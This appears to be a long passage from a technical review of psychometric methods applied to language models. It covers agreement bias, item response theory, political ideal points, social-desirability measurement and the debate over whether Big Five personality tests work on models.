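Models can also misunderstand items in other ways. When Chidichimo and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the personality item "Tell the truth", it replied with a request for a phrase to rate, rather than a rating, in 478 of 512 attempts, apparently because it treated the item as an instruction. Forcing the model to choose a number would have hidden this confusion, and the answer could have looked like either honesty or bias.

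### Models may differ in bias because they share traits

The bias share describes differences between models, not the answers of any one model. For example, three models might all have an honesty of 4 and biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their reverse averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The two sets of averages have a correlation of +1 and the bias share is 100%, so a researcher could not rank these models by honesty, but could still say that all three score high on it.

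Some evidence supports shared traits of this kind. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven psychological instruments to nine deployed models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Most models scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and concern for fairness, and low on dominance and moral disengagement. The models' Big Five scores were generally higher and more tightly clustered than people's, except on extraversion. The researchers attribute this profile to similar training and safety goals.

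A classifier trained on the other runs could still identify which of the nine models had produced a new set of answers with about 81–83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The differences between the models are therefore reproducible, but a stable response bias would help the classifier as much as a trait would.

The models in Meyer and colleagues' larger sample did not share such a clearly favourable profile, and their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale. The difference may come from the samples, since most of the 56 models are open-weight and some have only about a billion parameters. It may also come from the response scale, because on a scale from 1 to 5, the distance of the trait estimate from 3 and the size of the bias estimate cannot add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything has a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 2. It would be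 wrong to describe such a model as moderate, because the questionnaire detected no trait.

The study treats each model as one respondent in its default state and counts different sizes from the same family separately. These respondents are not independent, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The study also used a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference for 4 over 3 can become a 4 every time. The researchers doubt that random sampling would change the result much, given the size of the effects.

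The study also does not conclude that models have no dispositions. Many items in human questionnaires, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body or a social life, so better tests might find stable traits that these miss. Alternatively, models' behaviour may depend too much on context for any human-like trait to exist. The study provides strong evidence against using these questionnaires to rank models, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

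### The same problem in moral judgments

Personality and attitudes to risk are not values, so the bias shares may not carry over to moral questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied similar arithmetic to 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using random sampling at a temperature of 1. A model might be asked whether it approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let *p*₊ be the probability that it favours the action when "yes" means approval, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Huang calculates:

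$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here *z* is the model's stance and *b* is its tendency to say "yes". If the model says yes to the approval question 70% of the time and no to the opposition question 50% of the time, *z* and *b* both equal 0.2, which means the model slightly favours both the action and saying yes.

Some models had very large biases. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70, towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost none, at −0.03. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their meaning and order, GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of +0.42 towards whichever label meant "yes", which reversing the question had not revealed.

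Despite this strong response bias, the models judged individual dilemmas consistently. Huang also asked them to rate each option on a numerical scale, and to state a decision in their own words, which another model then classified. Across the dilemmas, the median correlation between these two measures was 0.87. The bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and almost disappeared where its view was firm, so a constant *b* for each respondent is a simplification. The two measures would also agree if the model had a separate stable response to each dilemma, so their agreement is not evidence of a single value behind the responses.

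It is harder to say what counts as bias in other moral scenarios. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 scenarios in paired versions. In one pair, the first version asks the model whether to have a friend put down a badly injured deer, and the second asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. The rate of answering "no" to both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers call this omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever the outcome.

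A model could give these answers because it favours the word "no" or because it treats people as more responsible for what they do than for what they allow, a position many moral philosophers defend. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because "no" always meant inaction in these scenarios. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The rates averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random set.

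Ratings on a single scale raise the same difficulty. In the word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff, the constant differences between models were especially large for morality. Kriegmair and Wulff treat these differences as bias, but they could also mean that some models judge more leniently across the board. Ratings on a scale that runs in only one direction cannot rule this out.

### What balanced keying can correct

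The standard remedy is balanced keying, which uses equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A constant preference for high numbers then raises half the recoded answers and lowers the other half by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. In the honesty example, a balanced scale gives 3.3.

Psychologists disagree about whether to balance questionnaires with reverse-worded items. van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, analysed 700 patients' answers to a balanced questionnaire on fatigue. They found signs of inattention and confusion, and recommend using ten items worded in the same direction instead. They also point out that someone who claims to be both tired and fit may have misread a question rather than have a habit of agreeing. Either would be counted as bias in the response equation.

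But a scale cannot reveal such contradictions if all its items run in the same direction. Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019), in *True or False?*, tested the consequences on 12,987 students in São Paulo. Scales made only of reverse-keyed items predicted the students' language and mathematics results almost twice as well as scales made only of forward-keyed items, and correcting for agreement bias narrowed the gap. They attribute this to students who agree with everything, who tend to do worse in tests but are scored as conscientious by a forward-keyed scale. The case for reverse-keyed items is stronger for models than for people, because bias accounts for most of the differences between models on personality scales.

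Balancing a scale corrects the total score for agreement bias but leaves the bias in the individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* used fully balanced scales and still needed a separate factor for agreement bias to describe the items adequately. A factor analysis of models' answers needs one too, or the bias may look like a value.

The correction also assumes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally open to bias, which *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls improbable. If the bias is 1.0 on forward-keyed items and 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate is still too high by half the difference, or 0.3. It is also hard to write good opposites for values, because the opposite of loyalty could be betrayal, indifference or impartiality. Meyer and colleagues propose keeping the statements and reversing the response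 scale for half of them, so that 5 sometimes means strong disagreement. They tested only a reversal of the whole scale, which did not remove the problem.

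## Item response theory applied to models' political and personality answers

An average gives every item the same weight, even on a questionnaire with balanced keying. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates how much each item reveals about a respondent. Psychologists use it widely for exams, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. It can also describe values, with agreement in place of a correct answer.

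### From a position to a probability

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, is for items with two possible answers. It gives the probability that respondent *i* agrees with item *j*:

$$P(x_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)]}$$

Here θ is the respondent's position on the dimension, usually scaled so that the average respondent is at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty *b* is the position at which agreement and disagreement are equally likely. (The letter stood for response bias in the earlier equations, but here it describes the item.) The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. Two honesty items, both with a difficulty of 0, show its effect:

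| Discrimination | Probability of agreeing at θ = +1 | Probability of agreeing at θ = −1 | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Suppose a respondent is equally likely to be at +1 or −1 on honesty. Agreeing with the first item raises the chance that it is at +1 from 50% to 82%, while agreeing with the second raises it only to 55%, so the second item reveals almost nothing about honesty. Answers to the second item may still be stable but item-specific, because the 0.55 probability of agreement is an average across respondents at +1, some of which may always agree while others always disagree.

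The last column is the item's Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which measures how precisely an answer locates the respondent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard error of an estimated position as roughly 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. Ten items like the first give a standard error of 0.42 near the middle of the scale. Ten items like the second give a standard error of 3.2, which is useless when most respondents lie between −2 and +2.

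How much information an item gives also depends on the respondent's position on the trait being measured. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the half of the items most informative about models with an ability of −1 with the half most informative about models with an ability of +1. The two halves shared only 23% of the items that appeared in either, less than the 33% expected from two random halves. Similarly, a statement against cruelty that every model endorses gives almost no information about how the models differ.

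### Ordered answers

Most value questionnaires offer several ordered answers, such as strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. The graded response model applies the logistic curve to the probability of choosing a given answer or a higher one:

$$P(x_{ij} \ge k \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_j(\theta_i-b_{jk})]}$$

Each answer above the lowest has its own threshold *b*. With a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds at −1, 0 and +1, a respondent at 0 has a 0.82 probability of choosing at least "disagree", 0.50 of choosing at least "agree" and 0.18 of choosing "strongly agree". Subtracting neighbouring figures gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.18 for the four answers, from lowest to highest.

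The partial credit model compares only neighbouring answers. The same curve gives the probability of answer *k*, given that the respondent chooses either *k* or the answer just below it. The original version gives all items equal discrimination, and the generalised version lets it vary. With the same numbers as before, the four probabilities are 0.09, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.09. The thresholds therefore mean different things in this model and the previous one, so they are not directly comparable.

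Estimating the thresholds can show that respondents use the answer labels differently. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model playing human survey respondents answered "not really" rather than "not at all" to express no use, and hardly ever chose the lowest answer. Cronbach's alpha was still about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human figure, so the usual reliability check did not reveal the problem.

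### What the formulas assume

An item-specific response that affects only one item lowers that item's discrimination. If it extends to a few similar items or to one group of models, it violates an assumption of item response theory.

Unidimensionality means one position per respondent is enough to account for the answers to all the items. If models have one habit for lies to friends, another for lies to companies and a third for lies in fiction, the honesty items will form three clusters, and a single position will predict the answers poorly.

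Local independence means that among respondents at the same position, the answer to one item does not help predict the answer to another. If such respondents agree with each of two items half the time, they should agree with both a quarter of the time, but if the items are near-paraphrases, the respondents will agree with both almost half the time. The analysis then counts the same evidence twice and makes the estimated position look too precise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a related problem in their models' survey answers. A model that chose 4 for an early positive statement tended to choose 4 again for similarly worded items, even ones from different subscales.

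Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when respondents from different groups have the same position on the trait being measured but different probabilities of giving a particular answer. One developer's models may be more honest overall without any DIF. But if two models are equally honest and only one was specially trained on bribery, the bribery item will make them appear to differ in honesty.

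Stewart, Botter and colleagues (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026) checked a safety benchmark for multiple dimensions and for DIF. They used the results of 81 language models on 398 harmful requests from HarmBench, counting an answer as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score. They fitted IRT models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest, repeating this with five different splits. The last column below converts the prediction error (log-loss) into the typical probability that each IRT model gave to the actual results.

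| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, unnamed | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three types of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven areas of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types were direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. A single tendency to refuse harmful requests does not explain the results well. But more than half of the improvement over the simplest model came from changing the shape of the curve, without adding dimensions. A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would therefore overstate the evidence for several dimensions.

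Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, matching them on overall tendency to refuse. A few items showed DIF, but most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on scores for the same type of request or area of harm. The differences were therefore probably not item-specific, though 32 models are too few to rule this out. HarmBench measures refusals rather than stated values, but the same checks would work on a value questionnaire.

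### Political answers and refusals to take sides

Most IRT research on language models concerns ability, where answers are right or wrong, and only a few studies have applied IRT to models' own political, moral or personality answers. Ye and colleagues found little work with ordered answers or several dimensions, and only early attempts to test for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. Even the moral questions in this literature usually have an answer key. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) analysed the "moral scenarios" section of the MMLU exam, which tests whether a model can identify the conventional judgment. Even with an answer key, one dimension fitted this section poorly. The first eigenvalue was only 2.6 times the second, compared with about 8.5 times for the section on moral disputes.

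For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, such as taxation, abortion and gun control, and collected 105 open-ended responses to each from six models. The models were the standard versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, plus a liberal and a conservative copy of each that the researchers had fine-tuned. A seventh model, Mistral Small, classified each response as one of four degrees of agreement or as declining to answer.

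The analysis had two stages. In the first, a 2PL model estimated each model's tendency to decline. In the second, a generalised partial credit model used the remaining responses to place each model between left and right. (The formulas in the paper have a minus sign in the denominator where the standard model has a plus, apparently a misprint, since the researchers fitted the models with established software.)

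| | Standard version | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 declined | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B declined | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The standard versions fell between their fine-tuned copies on the left–right scale. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking sides, contrary to earlier claims that they are partisan. For example, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found that 24 models were on average left of centre on several political tests. The two findings are compatible, because a model that usually declines to answer can still lean left when a test requires it to choose.

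Separating refusals from opinions is an improvement, because a scale that combines them can score a refusal as a moderate position. The left–right result is much weaker. Four of the six models had been trained to be liberal or conservative, so the researchers partly built the left–right dimension into the sample. They also drew on the same scale of social and economic conservatism for the fine-tuning and the test statements, so an item with high discrimination may just be one that the training affected strongly. The most discriminating statements in this sample were about universal access to state-funded healthcare and whether free markets give businesses enough reason to serve the greater good. Those statements might not separate ordinary models from different developers.

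The dimension for declining to answer has the same problem, since all four fine-tuned models declined far less often than the two standard ones. The 630 sets of responses also come from only six models, but the analysis counts each set as a separate respondent to meet a rule of at least five respondents per item.

ChatGPT's left–right position is particularly uncertain. It declined 92.55% of the time, which left only about eight of its 105 answers per run for the second stage, and the statements it did judge may not be typical. The study also put economic and social views on one scale, which the researchers describe as a simplification for a pilot study. A model with conservative economic views and liberal social ones could therefore look the same as a moderate.

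### Ideal points

Political scientists use a similar method to place legislators by their votes. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes the standard version as an application of IRT, with votes as the items and the legislator's position, or ideal point, as θ. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues used this family of methods to compare 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices, and answer 46 survey questions as voters.

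A model's position depended heavily on whether the comparison used court cases, bills or a survey. In a one-dimensional IRT analysis of the court cases, every model shown was to the left of Chief Justice Roberts. A principal components analysis of the survey placed every model on the Democratic side and the most liberal ones well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. A single left–right dimension should not produce such reversals, though some may be noise because many of the models lie close together.

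The human data also determine much of what these scales measure. The survey analysis included 60,000 voters and only 41 language models, so the voters' answers effectively define the dimension. The result shows which side of an American political divide a model's answers fall on, but not that the differences between models follow the same divide. A model's answers did not always lean the same way across issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. An issue-adjusted statistical model would suit such data because it gives each respondent a general position and allows for deviations on particular issues.

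Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1 and calculating the variance. On the survey, the models' variance averaged 0.60, equivalent to about 82% of answers on one side, while the median voter's was 0.79, or about 73%. On the court cases, the models' median variance was 0.99, or about 55% of decisions on one side. They suggest that the text of a court case rarely makes its political direction obvious. If that is right, the models' consistency on the survey may depend partly on recognising which answer is the liberal one.

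Their second measure of consistency is less informative. It uses the standard error of each respondent's estimated position in a 2PL analysis of the survey. With fixed item parameters, two respondents who answer all the items and have the same estimated position also have the same standard error, even if one answers more erratically. The measure therefore mostly reflects a respondent's position on the scale.

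Instruction training seems to account for much of the consistency. In three model families, the base versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative survey answers, while the instruction-trained versions answered about as consistently as strong partisans and took positions close to those of strong Democrats. The base versions' even mix probably didn't come from guessing, because their most common answers stayed the same more than 85% of the time when the researchers reversed the options.

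These positions also depend on the roles the models were playing. When asked to answer as language models instead of as voters, several refused to take positions, much as ChatGPT did in Wachter and colleagues' study.

### Measuring social desirability

Balanced keying corrects for a preference for one end of the scale, but not for social desirability. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured this effect directly by having nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered a questionnaire twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression.

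The models rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers analysed the ratings with a graded response model. The models also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, rating on another seven-point scale which statement described them better and by how much. The statements in each pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable. For example, one pair contrasted respecting others with remaining calm under pressure, and another contrasted cutting others to pieces with disliking oneself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability. On a separate list of 100 trait words, these two models' ratings each correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

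Counting how often a respondent chooses each trait would not give comparable scores. Each choice in favour of one trait counts against another, so a respondent high on every trait could receive the same totals as one low on every trait. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian IRT model, which gives each statement a utility μ that depends on the respondent's position on the relevant trait. The comparison depends on the difference between the right-hand and left-hand statements:

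$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R-\mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Ordered thresholds then turn η into probabilities for the seven answers. If the wish to look good adds 2 to the utilities of both statements, the difference stays the same, although separate ratings of the two statements would both rise.

For each model and trait, the researchers divided the average change between the two instructions by the standard deviation of that change across personas. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction with ratings, but only four shifts were significant with matched pairs, though some models still changed noticeably.

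Despite this improvement, scores from the pairs generally matched the personas' intended profiles less closely than scores from the ratings did, though most correlations were still at least 0.50. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because they supplied 60 answers per questionnaire and the pairs supplied only 30.

The experiment shows how far models can change their answers when told to impress, but not how much desirability already affects their ordinary answers. The scoring also assumed that each item worked the same way under both instructions. If the instruction to impress changed how some items worked more than others, this differential item functioning (DIF) could have distorted the estimated shifts. Matched pairs would be useful for studying values because they would make a model choose between honesty, kindness and fairness, all of which it can endorse on separate rating scales.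 But they would also remove much of the information about how strongly it endorses all three.

### When too much of a trait lowers agreement

In the 2PL and graded response models, a higher position on the dimension always moves the answer in the same direction. This may be wrong for values. Both a libertarian and a socialist might reject the statement that current taxes are about right. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two logistic curves:

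$$P \propto \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a(\theta-b_l)]} \times \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a(b_u-\theta)]}$$

The probability is high between the lower limit *b*ₗ and the upper limit *b*ᵤ, and falls outside that range. In one example, a model has to choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

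The researchers tested the method on colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and the tendency to answer without knowing. GPT-4.1 set the limits by reading each item, and the researchers used prompts to push models from six families in either direction. A model's estimated position on one benchmark predicted its behaviour on new tasks, which is some evidence of a dimension. But as in the study by Wachter and colleagues, the researchers created much of the variation themselves. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more tendencies.

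Using the wrong curve can hide a real dimension. If respondents at 0 usually agree with the statement about taxes and those at +1 and −1 usually disagree, a 2PL model will estimate a discrimination near zero. The item will look unrelated to political position, even though the answer depends on it.

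## The dispute over personality tests for language models

Much of the research on how models describe themselves uses Big Five questionnaires, and its conclusions appear to conflict. Some researchers report that large models answer the questionnaires reliably and validly, while others report that the five traits do not appear in the answers at all. Both groups' statistics are mostly sound, but the groups disagree about who counts as a respondent and what a valid test has to show.

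In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) make a case for the tests. They argue that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities and values of the people who wrote their training data, and that human questionnaires can detect these traits.

### Respondents made from prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in detail in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. The revised preprint covers 18 models up to GPT-4o. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes its test framework as the first scientifically validated one of its kind.

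To make the answers vary, the researchers combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, and treated each of the 1,250 resulting prompts as a respondent. The biographies mostly describe tastes and circumstances, such as a fondness for mushroom ravioli, a job in an animal shelter or a peanut allergy. Each respondent answered 419 items, which came from a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and from scales on emotion, aggression, values and creativity. The model saw one item at a time, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones.

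For reliability, the researchers required three measures of internal consistency, including Cronbach's alpha, to reach 0.70. For convergent validity, scores on the same trait had to correlate at 0.60 or more across the two questionnaires. For discriminant validity, those correlations had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Each trait also had to relate to the other scales as it does in people; for example, more agreeable respondents had to report less aggression.

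| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All the base models failed. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones generally did better, and five of the 18 models reached an average margin of 0.40. Flan-PaLM 540B also reproduced several relationships found in people. For example, its conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. In another experiment, the researchers asked for nine levels of each trait, using adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the scores closely followed the requested level.

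Random noise could not produce these results, but the prompts may have contributed to them. Both questionnaires used the same 1,250 prompts, so an answer format that pushed a model towards one end of the scale could shift both sets of scores and make them agree. The discriminant check can help detect such a shift, because it would also make different traits correlate. The results on this check are less impressive. Subtracting the table's second figure from its first gives an average correlation between different traits, ignoring sign, of 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Serapio-García and colleagues note that these traits are only weakly correlated in people.

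They gave three reasons for not using conventional factor analysis as their main check. First, they were applying existing tests rather than constructing new ones. Second, their respondents were 50 biographies, each repeated 25 times with different instructions, so the data lacked the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs. Third, they scored each trait as an average of its items, so they considered the factor structure unimportant as long as the averages passed the other checks.

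The point about repeated biographies is correct, but it also weakens their other correlations, which come from the same 50 biographies. The argument about averages is less convincing because of their own exploratory factor analysis. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, even though its reliability was excellent and it met the thresholds for convergent and discriminant validity on average. A model can therefore pass the main checks even when most items do not group as the questionnaire's design predicts.

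### When the expected factors do not appear

Sühr and colleagues took their 100 personas from an early version of this study but judged the answers by their factor structure. People's answers to their 60-item Big Five questionnaire form five clear blocks of items. None of the three language models they tested reproduced these blocks, and only GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones. When the language models could see their earlier answers, a five-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. People's answers to a similar questionnaire had a CFI of 0.71, which is still well short of a good fit.

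The researchers also compared the models, run without personas, with more than a million people on a shorter questionnaire. They subtracted the average recoded score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on forward-keyed ones, which gives about zero for a typical person. The difference was 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's difference was higher than 89% of people's, which is not statistically unusual. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the PaLM models might simulate a range of people better, or that the 300-item questionnaire might suit models better. The good result for GPT-4o in the revised preprint fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

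In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg compared 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models with the answers of 365 people in Britain. They used no personas and varied only the models' temperature. The questionnaires were the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadism and entitlement. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. On the HEXACO, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. A preference for one end of the response scale would produce this pattern.

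The average scores gave a misleadingly favourable picture of GPT-4. In people, the correlations between Honesty-Humility and the four dark traits ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's ranged from −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher who looked only at the average scores could have concluded that the questionnaires worked. GPT-3.5's were about +0.41, so runs that scored higher on Honesty-Humility also tended to score higher on dark traits such as sadism.

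Peereboom and colleagues use repeated samples from one model as their respondents, as Münker's study of humour does. They accept that this method cannot estimate a model's traits if the model resembles an individual more than a population.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for language models. The original human items were not, but items adapted for models could be suitable. They then gave the models the most suitable questionnaire. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in total scores, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Because the researchers had already checked the items, questions about parties and other human experiences are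 unlikely to fully explain why the Big Five fail to appear.

The 3% figure shows that differences between models were small relative to everything else that varied, but it would change if the researchers varied more or fewer things. The models' training may also explain the collapse. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end than their base versions did. Suppose half the models in a sample are tuned and score 0.2 points higher on all four traits, while within each half the traits are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gap between the halves adds 0.01 to both the variances and the covariances, so the traits correlate at 0.01/0.0109, or 0.92. The collapsed trait could then reflect little more than which models were instruction-tuned. Analysing only the instruction-tuned models would test this.

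Human personality data contain a weaker version of the same pattern. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used a language model to analyse trait words from classic studies and found a general factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in earlier human data. People also differ along several other dimensions, whereas the 244 models' scores on four of the Big Five scales hardly differ except along this one.

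### Why both sides can be right

Both sets of results make sense if the respondents in one set differ more in the trait than those in the other. Suppose that two studies use the same questionnaire and that response bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 points in each. In the first study, the respondents are personas whose trait positions have a standard deviation of 1. Bias accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance in their scores, and the averages of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate at −0.60, not far from the human figures. In the second, the respondents are models without personas, and the trait has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Bias accounts for 86% of the variance, and the correlation is +0.72, similar to the figures that Meyer and colleagues found for 56 models.

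Good results with personas are evidence that a model can portray different people and keep each portrayal consistent across questionnaires. This is useful to anyone who wants simulated survey respondents or a chatbot with a particular character, but it is little help in choosing between two models that will run without personas.

### How the biographies create an honesty factor

A replication of the study behind the HEXACO inventory shows how strongly the choice of personas can affect the result. In the original 2004 study, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) had GPT-4 write 310 biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and three personality facts, two positive and one negative. GPT-4 then rated every adjective as each character.

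When the researchers extracted six factors, as in the HEXACO, only those for dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness were internally consistent. They preferred a ten-factor solution because it had the highest average alpha, 0.73. Eight of the ten factors resembled HEXACO dimensions or parts of them, with emotionality split into gendered traits, sentimentality and anxiety. The other two, which they named "Unheroic" and "Unartistic", had no clear human counterpart.

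The choice of ten factors is uncertain. Some factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, which suggests that the researchers did not recode adjectives with negative loadings before calculating alpha. If so, choosing the solution with the highest average alpha would favour factors whose adjectives all have loadings with the same sign.

Dishonesty was the first factor in the ten-factor solution for the main population, led by "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive". No such factor appeared in another population of GPT-4 characters, whose biographies contained milder faults such as bad time management. Every character in that population gave the same answer to 44 adjectives, including "dishonest", "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", so those words could not contribute to any factor. Mercer and colleagues attributed this to how GPT-4 had written the biographies and corrected it for the main population,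 where one character was a kind and patient pet carer who sometimes manipulates people. Only seven adjectives then received identical answers. The main population also had a wider range of occupations, but the researchers consider the stronger faults the most likely reason for the dishonesty factor. A study that used only one of these populations could have concluded that GPT-4 has a prominent honesty dimension or that it has none, depending on which population it used.

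Other models gave similar answers when they received the same biographies. Mercer and colleagues compared scores on a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire with the factors from GPT-4's adjective ratings. The average absolute correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 itself, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Phi-4, but only 0.22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. Among the more capable models, then, a respondent's position depended much more on the biography than on which model answered.

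Results for GPT-4 in the other studies fit this explanation. Peereboom and colleagues found mostly arbitrary factors when they gave it no persona. Sühr and colleagues gave it short biographies about tastes and circumstances and found a partial separation of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Mercer and colleagues gave it explicit personality facts and found several coherent factors. The studies also used different questionnaires and versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is only suggestive.

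### Where the structure of persona answers comes from

A model given a biography that mentions one fault has to infer the subject's answers to 1,710 questions largely from what it has learned about people, and there is good evidence that it has learned a lot. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers derived a representation of each trait in Qwen 2.5-7B from contrasting examples of behaviour, without using information about how the traits relate to one another. The relationships among these representations still matched the structure of millions of human ratings. The researchers conclude that the structure is latent in language. However, a model can represent the fact that organised people tend to be punctual without being organised itself.

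Models also tend to exaggerate the correlations they have learned. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 Llama and Qwen models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and had the models predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales but made them too strong, even after a correction for measurement error. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 and other models. When a correlation was 0.10 higher among people, it was about 0.14 higher in the model's answers. Predictions based on similarity of wording showed less exaggeration, so overlapping vocabulary is probably not the only cause.

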